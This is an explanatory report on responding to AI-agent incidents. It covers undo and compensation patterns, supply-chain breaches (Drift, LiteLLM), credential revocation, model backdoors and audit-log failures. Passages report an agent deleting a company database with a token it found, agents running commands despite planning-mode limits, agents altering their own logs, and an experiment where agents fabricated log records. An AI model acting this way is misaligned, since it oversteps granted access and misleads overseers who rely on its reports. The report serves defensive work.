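A stop works best in the system that holds the data. The PocketOS agent could run commands and had found a token, so making its usual tools read-only would not have prevented it from using that token. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as one sent to a person's phone. He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee admitted there was a bug in how Cursor enforced its planning mode, after an agent kept running commands despite being told to run nothing. A company should therefore test each stop on its own system before it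 needs one.

Approval requests interrupt normal work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied several approval rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. A simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have required approval 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading them. It is better to require approval only for actions that would be hard to undo.

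### How many organisations can stop one quickly

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 3,400 of them for its 2026 poll. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA reports elsewhere that only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly.

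The last figure is the most useful, because people who have never tested a shutdown can only guess how long it takes. Even an hour may be too long, since at the support desk it would mean 400 more wrong addresses.

Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, surveyed 459 organisations. Its *Data Security & Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that 30% had formally deployed a "kill switch" for AI. Its *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) reports that 21% could automatically end a misbehaving agent's access. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but its results are consistent with ISACA's.

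The headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) overstates its evidence. The information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 34% chose kill switches and another 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A bank can still have some controls in the area where it is least prepared.

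A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or days. Most organisations should therefore plan for an agent to do damage before they stop it.

### What an undo can reach

Restoring an agent's internal state, which includes its conversation, plan and record of completed steps, does not by itself reverse changes the agent has made elsewhere, such as a charge on a customer's card. The restored agent may even charge the card again if it has no record of the first charge. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to restrict such retries. Replit's rollback went further than most because it restored the code, the database and the agent's conversation together, but it could not have recalled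 a sent email.

Agents' actions fall into three groups. A team can completely undo a reversible action, for example by restoring a private file from a copy that nobody else has changed. For a compensable action, a further action such as a refund is an acceptable remedy. An irreversible action, such as sending one customer's medical details to another, has no adequate remedy.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or program responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action can therefore become harder to undo over time. For example, a wrong address is harder to undo once the warehouse has used it.

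In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring the original also removed a legitimate edit made after the agent's. A merge that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a simple comparison with the original would have missed the loss.

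### A five-step order as a saga

Software engineers use the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, for tasks with several steps. It pairs each action with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, most recent first.

Suppose a customer orders three engraved lamps for €120 and uploads a drawing for the engraving. The agent creates the order, charges the card, emails a confirmation, reduces the stock from ten to seven, and deletes the drawing from the upload folder.

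| Step | Action | Compensating action | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the order | Cancel the order | Work that the workshop has already started |
| 2 | Charge €120 | Refund €120 | Days without the money, and any fee |
| 3 | Email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer may have acted on the first email |
| 4 | Reduce the stock by three | Increase the stock by three | Sales refused while the stock looked too low |
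| 5 | Delete the drawing | Restore a saved copy | The whole deletion, if nobody saved a copy |

Call the actions T1 to T5 and the compensating actions C1 to C5. If step 4 fails, the full sequence is:

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

The software sends the correction, refunds the money and cancels the order. It does not run C4, because the stock never changed and running C4 would add three lamps that do not exist.

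Compensation also preserves changes others have made since. Suppose all five steps succeed, the company sells two more lamps, and staff then discover that the agent charged the wrong customer. The stock is now five. Adding back the agent's three lamps gives the correct figure of eight, while restoring the earlier figure of ten would leave out the later sale.

The order of the steps matters too. The agent could reserve the stock before charging the card, and send the email only after both have succeeded. If there weren't enough lamps, it would then only have to cancel the order. The deletion should come last, and it is safer to move the drawing to a holding folder for a few days first, which is the same idea as Railway's 48-hour delay.

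### Where the saga fails

The pattern was designed for steps that report failure. When an agent completes a wrong action without an error, no failure report triggers the compensation. Replit's agent and the PocketOS agent both completed their deletions without a technical fault. The PocketOS deletion was also not part of a planned sequence, so nobody could have paired it with a compensating action in advance. In such cases, a person or a monitor has to detect the mistake and start the reversal.

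Sometimes it is unclear whether a step took place. If the connection fails just after the agent requests the €120 charge, retrying may charge the customer twice, and a refund may fail because there was no charge. The usual remedy is to give each charge its own identifier and have the payment company ignore repeat requests with the same identifier. The software can then check the charge's status before retrying or refunding it.

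Compensating actions can also fail, for example when the payment company is offline or the customer has closed the card account. The software should save its progress, retry any steps that are safe to repeat and pass the rest to a person. It should not ask the same agent to improvise another fix, because an improvised fix caused the PocketOS deletion.

Other people may also act between the steps. Another customer who needs eight lamps might see only seven in stock and buy elsewhere, and increasing the stock later will not bring that customer back. The charge might push the wrong customer's card to its limit and cause a rent payment to fail. A refund then covers only part of the harm, and the company may owe further compensation that no program can calculate from the order alone.

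### Five classes of reversibility

A company can decide in advance which actions need more protection. Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting the tools that agents use into five classes, from R0 to R4. R0 covers actions that only read data. R1 requires exact restoration, while R2 allows compensation if the responsible person accepts the limited difference that remains. Their software assigns R3, for example, to destructive actions within a closed system when the tool's own description is the only information available. R4 includes sending content to outsiders and is the default for tools that nobody has classified.

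Their program asks for approval before actions in classes R2 to R4 and leaves the company's existing permissions in place for R0 and R1. It can also use the details of a request, since the same database tool may only read data in one request and delete a table in the next. At the support desk, looking up a customer would be R0. Changing an address could be R1 if the system saved the old one first and nothing had yet used the new one. Sending an email to a customer would be R4.

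The researchers classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in R4. These figures suggest that a general undo button would not help with a large share of the tools that can change something, though they don't measure how often agents use each tool.

The classifications are still uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the original list, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. The sample contained all 31 tools that the list had called exactly restorable, but the review gave only two tools that rating. Part of the difference came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change. A company should therefore test each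 R1 label by changing something on a copy of its system and then restoring it, as Waghmare and Sufi did with files and databases.

Existing tool labels are a poor substitute for the researchers' own classification. The protocol has labels for read-only and destructive tools, but none for actions that can be compensated. When the researchers relied on these labels, 118 of the 481 tools they could compare received a different class. Twenty tools that needed approval under their own classification would have run without it.

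### Building the response into the agent

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system in which the agent itself checks for incidents and responds to them. Each AIR rule names a tool, describes an incident in plain language and lists the steps to take. For example, a rule might cover copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, with steps to delete the copy and check for others.

Under AIR, the agent checks the result of each tool use against the rules for that tool. If the result fits a rule's description, the agent carries out the steps listed in that rule and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

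The researchers ran three kinds of agent on GPT-5 and gave them tasks from existing collections of risky behaviour. One agent wrote and ran code, one moved household objects in a simulation, and one used a web browser. Xiao and colleagues report detection above 90%, and remediation and prevention of repeats above 95%. Adding up their results for each category gives a more detailed picture:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remediated, where possible |
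|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 |
| Household simulation | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 of 143 (94%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 of 47 (91%) |

Remediation reached 96% overall, but only because the count leaves out incidents that nobody could reverse. For the code agent, the count excluded 18 of the 25 categories and more than three-quarters of the incidents. One excluded category was the deletion of sensitive files. AIR detected all eight deletions and wrote rules that prevented a repeat, but did not restore any files.

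The tests were also easier than a real incident in some ways. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection for the code agent fell to 85%, and some rules required the agent to restore a deleted file even though that was impossible. The test agents were following risky instructions, whereas nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. A company would have had to anticipate that mistake to write a rule for it.

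AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. However, none of these tasks used the code agent, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 for other reasons. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

A more basic limit is that AIR looks for an incident only after a tool call has finished, and with the code agent the check took about seven seconds on average. It might have detected the PocketOS deletion sooner than Crane did, but it could not have prevented it the first time. AIR is more useful against a series of harmful actions, because it can stop the agent after the first one. Even with a system like AIR running, backups should be kept where the agent can't access them, because the same model that made the mistake is used to check for it.

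## From August 2025: supply-chain compromise and stolen credentials

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a powerful token it found by chance in a file. Attackers search for such tokens, and a supplier that serves many companies may hold hundreds of them. In August 2025, attackers used tokens from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

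An AI system such as the support desk's agent relies on outside suppliers for many of its parts:

- Packages are ready-made pieces of software that developers build into their own. Installing one usually installs others that it needs, so a company may run hundreds that nobody there chose.
- Models come from a provider that runs them, or as files that the company downloads.
- Datasets serve to train, adapt or test a model. Planted examples in a dataset can change how the model behaves.
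- Plug-ins add functions to an assistant or a coding tool, often with the same permissions as the person using it.
- Tool servers offer tools to an agent over a network. Their operator can change what a tool does without the company installing anything.
- Connected services hold credentials for the company's own systems. A chat product may be able to read and edit the customer database, for example.

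One compromised supplier can harm many customers because they all install the same update or because the supplier stores a working credential for each of them. The customers approved the software or the connection long before the attack, so the attacker doesn't need to trick them into approving anything.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift belongs to Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Companies put Drift's chatbot on their websites and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another with a token instead of a password.

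The attack began in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code. The intruder later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop. Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder downloads material from Salesloft's GitHub account, adds a guest user and sets up automated workflows |
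| 8 to 18 August | Attackers copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They also open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects a "security issue" and revokes the connections between Drift and Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google warns publicly that attackers have stolen tokens and data |
| 28 August | Salesloft brings in the security firm Mandiant to investigate |
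| 7 September | Salesforce's connection to Salesloft returns to service |

The revocation came 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last theft that Google had dated. It closed the route into Salesforce, but most of the harm had probably happened by then. According to Wiz, a cloud-security company, Google also cancelled the affected Workspace tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft also took Drift offline for a time.

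In its notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to re-authenticate the Drift connection, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that it did not tell them the tokens had been stolen. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* adds that Salesloft said little more until Google's warning. A customer who followed the notice would have reconnected Drift and carried on working. If the customer had known about the theft, it could have started searching its Salesforce records, and replacing any passwords in its support tickets, six days earlier.

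Reconnecting was also risky because Drift would store the new tokens in the same environment from which the intruder had taken the old ones. Mandiant's investigation began eight days later, according to Hackread's *Salesloft Drift Breach Traced to GitHub Compromise and Stolen OAuth Tokens*. Leaving Drift disconnected until someone had checked that environment would have been safer.

Customers could not see the attackers in Salesloft's GitHub account or Drift's cloud, or tell which tokens they had stolen. The attackers accessed Salesforce with valid tokens from an approved application, so strong passwords and a second login step did not stop them. Customers could still disconnect Drift from their side, examine their logs and search their tickets.

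Salesloft had not told the software company Elastic that it was affected, but Elastic knew that it used Drift and opened an investigation. Its Salesforce data was safe, but attackers could have reached one email account through Drift's email connection. Most of the affected companies examined the data they had lost and warned customers whose passwords or keys appeared in support tickets, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. The breach therefore also endangered companies that had never used Drift.

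By early September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that publicly confirmed an impact. Google's count of 700 is far higher, but it includes some companies that may have lost nothing.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that sends requests to more than 100 language models through one interface. A company that runs it as a shared gateway stores its API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in LiteLLM's database, so an attacker who breaks into that one server can steal them all.

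On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which developers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the start to 10:39 UTC and reports that PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM believed the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own code.

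LiteLLM paused new releases. Over the next three days it published checksums of the safe versions and scripts for finding the malicious ones. A checksum, like the fingerprints used for images, lets customers confirm that they have the same file the team examined. LiteLLM and an outside firm, Veria Labs, also checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. These steps helped customers more than an announcement that the malicious versions were gone, because customers could use them to find out whether they had been exposed.

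*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports an estimate that, in 40 minutes, the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software. Pipelines often install the newest version of a package without anyone watching. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were not affected because the image used fixed, or "pinned", versions of its packages.

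In such attacks, malware on a developer's computer collects keys, and the attackers use some of them to publish another package that collects more keys (PyPI, 2026). In November 2026 an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to plant a program that stole secrets in at least 1,806 code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). A company that quickly replaces its stolen keys therefore also protects its customers.

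### LiteLLM in October 2026

The second LiteLLM attack, probably the most serious AI supply-chain case of late 2026, started with a key the team knew it had exposed. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that on 27 May someone put a configuration file into a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

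An attacker used it on 10 October, four and a half months later. The agent system held an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub issues that type of token after the second login step and does not ask for that step again, even for sensitive changes. The attacker used the token to run workflows that collected more tokens, including those of two engineers.

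Publishing a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, though Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it, so LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The valid signature gave customers no protection because it showed only that the file came from that pipeline.

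The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI version frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed available until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to them. A supplier can avoid that delay of nearly an hour by keeping someone on call with access to each place where it publishes.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. The estimate counts downloads rather than victims, and one pipeline can download a package many times. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. But within about four and a half hours of the release's publication, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access, so replacing keys the next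 morning was too late to prevent this.

LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and assumed that the attacker had all of the company's tokens. This was drastic but sensible, because the first explanations were partly wrong. An early summary on a Korean developers' forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), repeats the team's belief that the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. If the team had replaced only the credentials involved in that theory, it could have missed the master key again.

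Attackers also targeted companies that host models. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in November 2026, researchers found that attackers had stolen prompts from three such companies. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, stopped labeling 125 of the three companies' connections as retaining no data. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that a breach at the host Fireworks AI exposed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes note-taking software. Nobody could link most of the transcripts to a particular customer, which limits the harm but makes it hard to notify the right people. Replacing keys doesn't recover a stolen prompt, so a company that uses an outside host should keep a record of what it sends there.

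### Access tokens, refresh tokens, API keys and sessions

"Change your passwords" is poor advice after these attacks, because the attackers mostly held other credentials, which a new password may leave working.

| Credential | What it does | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Lets a program use a service for a short time, often an hour | When it expires, or earlier if the service can cancel it |
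| Refresh token | Gets new access tokens without another login | When someone revokes it, or when it expires, often after weeks or months |
| API key | Identifies a program each time it makes a request | Often only when someone revokes it |
| Session | Keeps a person logged in, usually through a cookie in the browser | When the person logs out, the session expires or an administrator ends it |

Suppose an attacker has copied the access token and refresh token that connect a chat product to the support desk's customer database. Access tokens last one hour, and the chat product received its current one at 09:55. At 10:00, an administrator revokes the refresh token, so nobody can use it to get a new access token. But the database checks only that an access token is genuine and has not expired, so the attacker's copy works until 10:55. At 1,000 records a minute, the attacker can take another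 55,000 records after the revocation.

The team may not know when the attacker last obtained an access token. If it was just before 10:00, the token works until almost 11:00. The safe assumption is therefore:

Latest possible use = time of revocation + full lifetime of an access token

Revoking a refresh token cancels the related access tokens on some services but not others. The team can check by making a harmless request with its own copy of the old access token. If the request succeeds, the attacker's copy still works too, and the team should disable the whole connection or suspend the account behind it, as it would for a misbehaving agent.

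### The procedure, in order

Suppose the support desk runs its agent through LiteLLM, and its build server installs the newest version of LiteLLM for every build. At 14:00 UTC on 21 October, a developer reads that version 1.107.0 is malicious.

1. Freeze updates. The team stops automatic installs, builds and deployments. At 14:00 the malicious Docker images were still available, and KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) notes that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them. A clean server that restarted at 14:05 could have become infected. The team also clears the version from any package cache of its own, because a private cache can go on supplying a file that PyPI has removed.

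2. Identify the affected versions and machines. The team compares its install records with the supplier's version numbers, times and checksums. It includes developers' laptops, and build servers that existed for only a few minutes. It can't limit the search to machines that ran the agent. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, warned in March that installing that version was enough to trigger the theft, while 1.82.7 did harm only when a program loaded it. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, describes another set of malicious packages that stole credentials even when someone cancelled the installation partway through.

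3. Disconnect the integration. For a package, this means taking the affected machines off the network while keeping their disks as evidence. For a connected service such as Drift, the company disables the connection in its own Salesforce account, since it can't rely on the supplier to do so in time.

4. Revoke the credentials at the issuing service. Deleting a key from a file does not cancel it, as LiteLLM's exposed master key showed. The service that issued the key has to refuse it from now on. When an intrusion at the coding tool OpenCode may have exposed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026, OpenCode told the 1.4% of users affected to revoke them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). The team works from a clean computer and ends active sessions at the same time.

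5. Rebuild from a trusted copy. The team sets up new machines from an image made before the attack and installs a version that the supplier has checked, by its exact number and checksum. In this case that was 1.106.2.

6. Issue new credentials. They go only to the rebuilt machines. This is also a good time to give each program its own key with fewer permissions and an expiry date.

7. Search for use of the old credentials. The search runs from the earliest possible theft to the latest possible use, and covers cloud accounts, code repositories, customer data and the bills for AI models. It should include failed requests. If a program outside the company tries a revoked key, someone has a copy of it, and whatever else was on the same machine has probably leaked too.

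The steps can overlap. Once the team finds one affected machine, one person can revoke its credentials while others look for more. The attacker was testing cloud credentials by about 16:10, so a team that started at 14:00 had roughly two hours.

A team can't always revoke every credential at once. It should start with those that can create other credentials or change software, such as those of a GitHub owner, a cloud administrator or a password store, because an attacker can use them to undo the rest of the response. Next come credentials for customer data and payments, followed by keys for AI models, which an attacker can use to run up a large bill but which usually give access to less. The team should also remove anything the attacker has added, since revoking a stolen token does not remove a new account like the guest user at Salesloft.

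### Why new keys must wait for a clean machine

Issuing a new key before removing the malware keeps the agent working, but the new key can be stolen too. In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) describe how the malware in that version used Python's startup process to run, stole credentials and loaded further code from outside. It ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

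Suppose the team saves a new database key on the infected server at 14:10 and revokes the old one at 14:12. At 14:15 a scheduled Python program runs to produce the daily report. The malware starts with it, finds the new key and sends it to the attacker. At 14:40 the team removes LiteLLM and closes the incident. The attacker now has a working key that the team believes is safe, and may keep it for months.

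In the recommended order, the team revokes the old key at 14:10, finishes the new server at 15:00 and issues the new key at 15:05. The agent is unavailable for 55 minutes while people handle the tickets. If the company can't accept that downtime, it can keep a clean spare server ready and issue a temporary key to it.

Removing the package alone does not make the old machine safe. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling, since an ordinary reinstall might leave them in place. The malware also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to return, and the attacker may have used it to install other programs. It is therefore better to follow Trent's advice and treat the developer's computer and the build server as already breached. Rebuilding a machine is also usually quicker than proving that it is clean.

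### When the model itself is suspect

An attacker may also alter a model. Suppose the support desk downloads its model as a file instead of renting one, and learns that someone broke into the site that distributes it. Some model file formats can run code when a program opens them. If the suspect file uses one of these formats, the team should treat the machine as infected and follow the whole procedure above.

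The team then computes the file's hash and compares it with the publisher's. A hash that the company saved when it first installed the model is a better reference, because an intruder who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it. If the hashes differ, the team has enough reason to stop using the file. A match shows only that the company has the file the publisher released. If the attacker altered the model before its release, the hash will still match, just as LiteLLM's signature was valid in October.

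While a model is under suspicion, the team goes back to a version from before the intrusion and checks that version's hash too. It also sets aside any model trained from the suspect one. A company that rents its model can't compute a hash, so it has to ask the provider which version was running on which dates, and switch to an earlier version or another provider if the answer is unclear.

Passing tests is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden backdoor, although a failed test does prove that something is wrong. An attacker can train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose one six-digit order number makes the agent skip the identity check. There are a million possible numbers, so a test with 10,000 different ones has only a 1% chance of including the trigger. The team also wouldn't know that the trigger is a number, since it could be a phrase,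 a date or a combination of ordinary details.

The company should therefore decide whether to trust a model based mainly on where it came from and who could change it. If the company must keep a doubtful model for a while, it can remove the tools that edit records and have people approve the model's other actions.

### How much a bill of materials helps

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. For an AI system, it can also cover models, datasets and tool servers. In an incident, its main use is to help the company quickly check whether it uses the compromised component.

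If the company runs 40 services and a developer needs half an hour to check each one by hand, checking them all takes 20 hours of work. Searching an up-to-date list takes a few minutes. After the October release, the attacker was testing stolen credentials within four and a half hours, so having the list could determine whether the company revokes its keys in time.

A list of the packages in a product can also show that an incident does not affect it. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's package for using its models. LiteLLM could tell its customers that they did not need to act, because its software contacts Mistral directly and does not include the package.

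A typical list would have helped less in the other cases. The March attack reached LiteLLM through a security scanner, which was part of the build process, not the finished product. Drift was a connected service, so a list of installed packages would not have included it. Elastic could act quickly because it knew it used Drift. A useful list therefore also has to cover build tools and outside services.

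The list also has to match what machines installed. A list from last month would show the support desk's LiteLLM version as 1.106.2, even if the build server had fetched 1.107.0 that morning. Install records would show the newer version. Pinning prevents the mismatch by keeping a service on the listed version until someone changes it, but the service also misses security fixes until then.

A bill of materials does not list the credentials a component could reach, which the team needs for the fourth step. The company can add this information by linking each component to the machines it runs on, and each machine to its entries in the inventory of keys and owners that Saul recommends. For the support desk, this would take perhaps a day. Without these links, the team would have to search for the keys while the attacker was trying them.

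## From August 2025: audit logs that miss, lose or misstate events

Most of the procedures so far depend on an audit log, which records who or what took each action, when, and with what authority. A response team uses it to find the sessions that read a malicious ticket, or any use of a stolen key. In August 2025, Microsoft's customers learned that Microsoft 365 Copilot had read some files without leaving a proper entry in the audit log.

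Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed the fault on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that used the audit log. When Copilot summarised a file for an employee, the log normally named the file, but sometimes it did not. According to his account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by chance, or an employee could cause it deliberately to hide what they were reading.

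Korman reported the fault at once. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft later told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in the following days in which the audit record listed the files again. heise's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the fault a year earlier, at a security conference in August 2024.

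Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. Its reasons are known only from his article. Microsoft said it gives a flaw a public identifier (a CVE number) when customers must act to protect themselves, and this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When Korman objected that this was not its published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical". Korman concedes that deciding by rating matches the policy, but he thinks customers needed to know.

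He is right about that. Customers had no update to install, but any company that had used the log to clear an employee, or to decide that nobody had opened a confidential file, needed to review that decision. Some could check users' mailboxes, where Microsoft also keeps Copilot conversations, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. The text of an answer might show which file it came from, even if the audit entry does not.

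### Five ways a log can fail

A missing file name is one of several faults that a responder may meet, and each calls for a search in different places.

| Failure | Sign | Records that may fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Event never recorded | Another system shows an effect, such as a delivered email, that has no entry | Mail gateway, database change history, sign-in records |
| Entry lost | The log stops early or skips a number, or a program holds a receipt for an entry that no longer exists | The calling program's own record, backups of the log |
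| Entry altered | A hash no longer matches, or two copies differ | A copy that another system received when the entry was new |
| Record expired or scattered | Searches find nothing before a certain date, or the parts of one action sit in several systems with no shared identifier | Exports, backups, the provider's copy |
| Action credited to the wrong identity | The entry names someone who was off duty, or an account that several people or programs share | Sign-in, device and token records |

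Events that software never recorded are the hardest to notice, because the log looks normal. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows how to look for them. In August 2025, the researchers built an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and changed its settings. After waiting 24 hours for the log entries to arrive, they found that four kinds of event listed in Microsoft's documentation were missing. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. For that period, Datadog Security Labs suggests searching sign-in and general activity records, which can show who used Copilot Studio but not which of these settings they changed.

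If an agent can write to its own log, the entries may be altered. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tampered with the log files of three of the four open-source agents they tested.

Records are often scattered even when nothing is broken. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, according to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. Each tool may therefore keep its own log in its own format. Microsoft deliberately stores details such as the time and the user in its audit log, but not the prompt or the answer. Investigators have to retrieve that text separately, as Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains.

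Wrong identities often come from shared accounts. If the support desk's agent and three employees all use one login for refunds, an entry under that login does not show who made the refund. Microsoft now gives each agent that it manages a directory identity with its own owners and sign-in logs, according to *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026). Responders also need to know how a product labels an agent's actions. When Copilot reads a file for an employee, the log records a Copilot interaction, not an ordinary file access, so a search for ordinary file accesses would miss the read even when logging works.

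### What a hash chain can detect

Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain. The software computes a short code, or hash, for each entry from the entry's content and the code of the entry before it:

Code of entry *n* = hash (code of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

In a toy version, suppose the support agent makes four refunds. The software computes a code for each refund by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the refund in euros and keeping the last two digits. The starting code is 10.

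| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20 | 7 × 10 + 20 = 90 | 90 |
| 2 | €45 | 7 × 90 + 45 = 675 | 75 |
| 3 | €30 | 7 × 75 + 30 = 555 | 55 |
| 4 | €80 | 7 × 55 + 80 = 465 | 65 |

If someone changes the second refund to €15, the check fails because the calculation gives 45 instead of 75. Replacing the stored code with 45 does not help, because the third entry's code then comes out as 45 instead of 55. To hide the change, the attacker has to recompute every later code, which makes the last one 95. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final code, 65, can still detect the change. Real systems use hashes such as SHA-256, whose codes are so long that nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same code.

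If the log loses the fourth entry in a crash, the codes 90, 75 and 55 are still correct, so the shorter chain passes the check. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, produced this failure by crashing a database that confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the calling programs had already received, and every chain still passed the check.

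A copy of code 65 kept outside the log would reveal the loss. But if the software never writes the fourth entry, code 65 never exists. The latest code is then 55 in both the log and the outside copy, so they match even though €80 is missing.

A valid chain is therefore evidence that nobody has changed the entries, but not that the log is complete, with an entry for every relevant action. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log that regularly publishes such codes on a blockchain, so that an outsider can check them without trusting the company. They state explicitly that they don't aim to ensure completeness. They also think write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite, is enough for a company's internal audits.

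### A log that the agent's software keeps about itself

The difference matters most when the software that runs the agent also writes the log. In one test, a hash chain of this kind flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28 (Dai, Yang and colleagues, *Hearsay*, 2026, cited in Zhao, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026).

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made the agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the agent left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified every time because the records were false when written and nobody changed them afterwards.

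The outside log recorded every message between the agent's software and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. The researchers then compared this log with the agent's own. Anything that appeared only in the outside log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the agent's log was a fabrication or an alteration.

This test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the rules in advance and applied them to new runs with a different model. They found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

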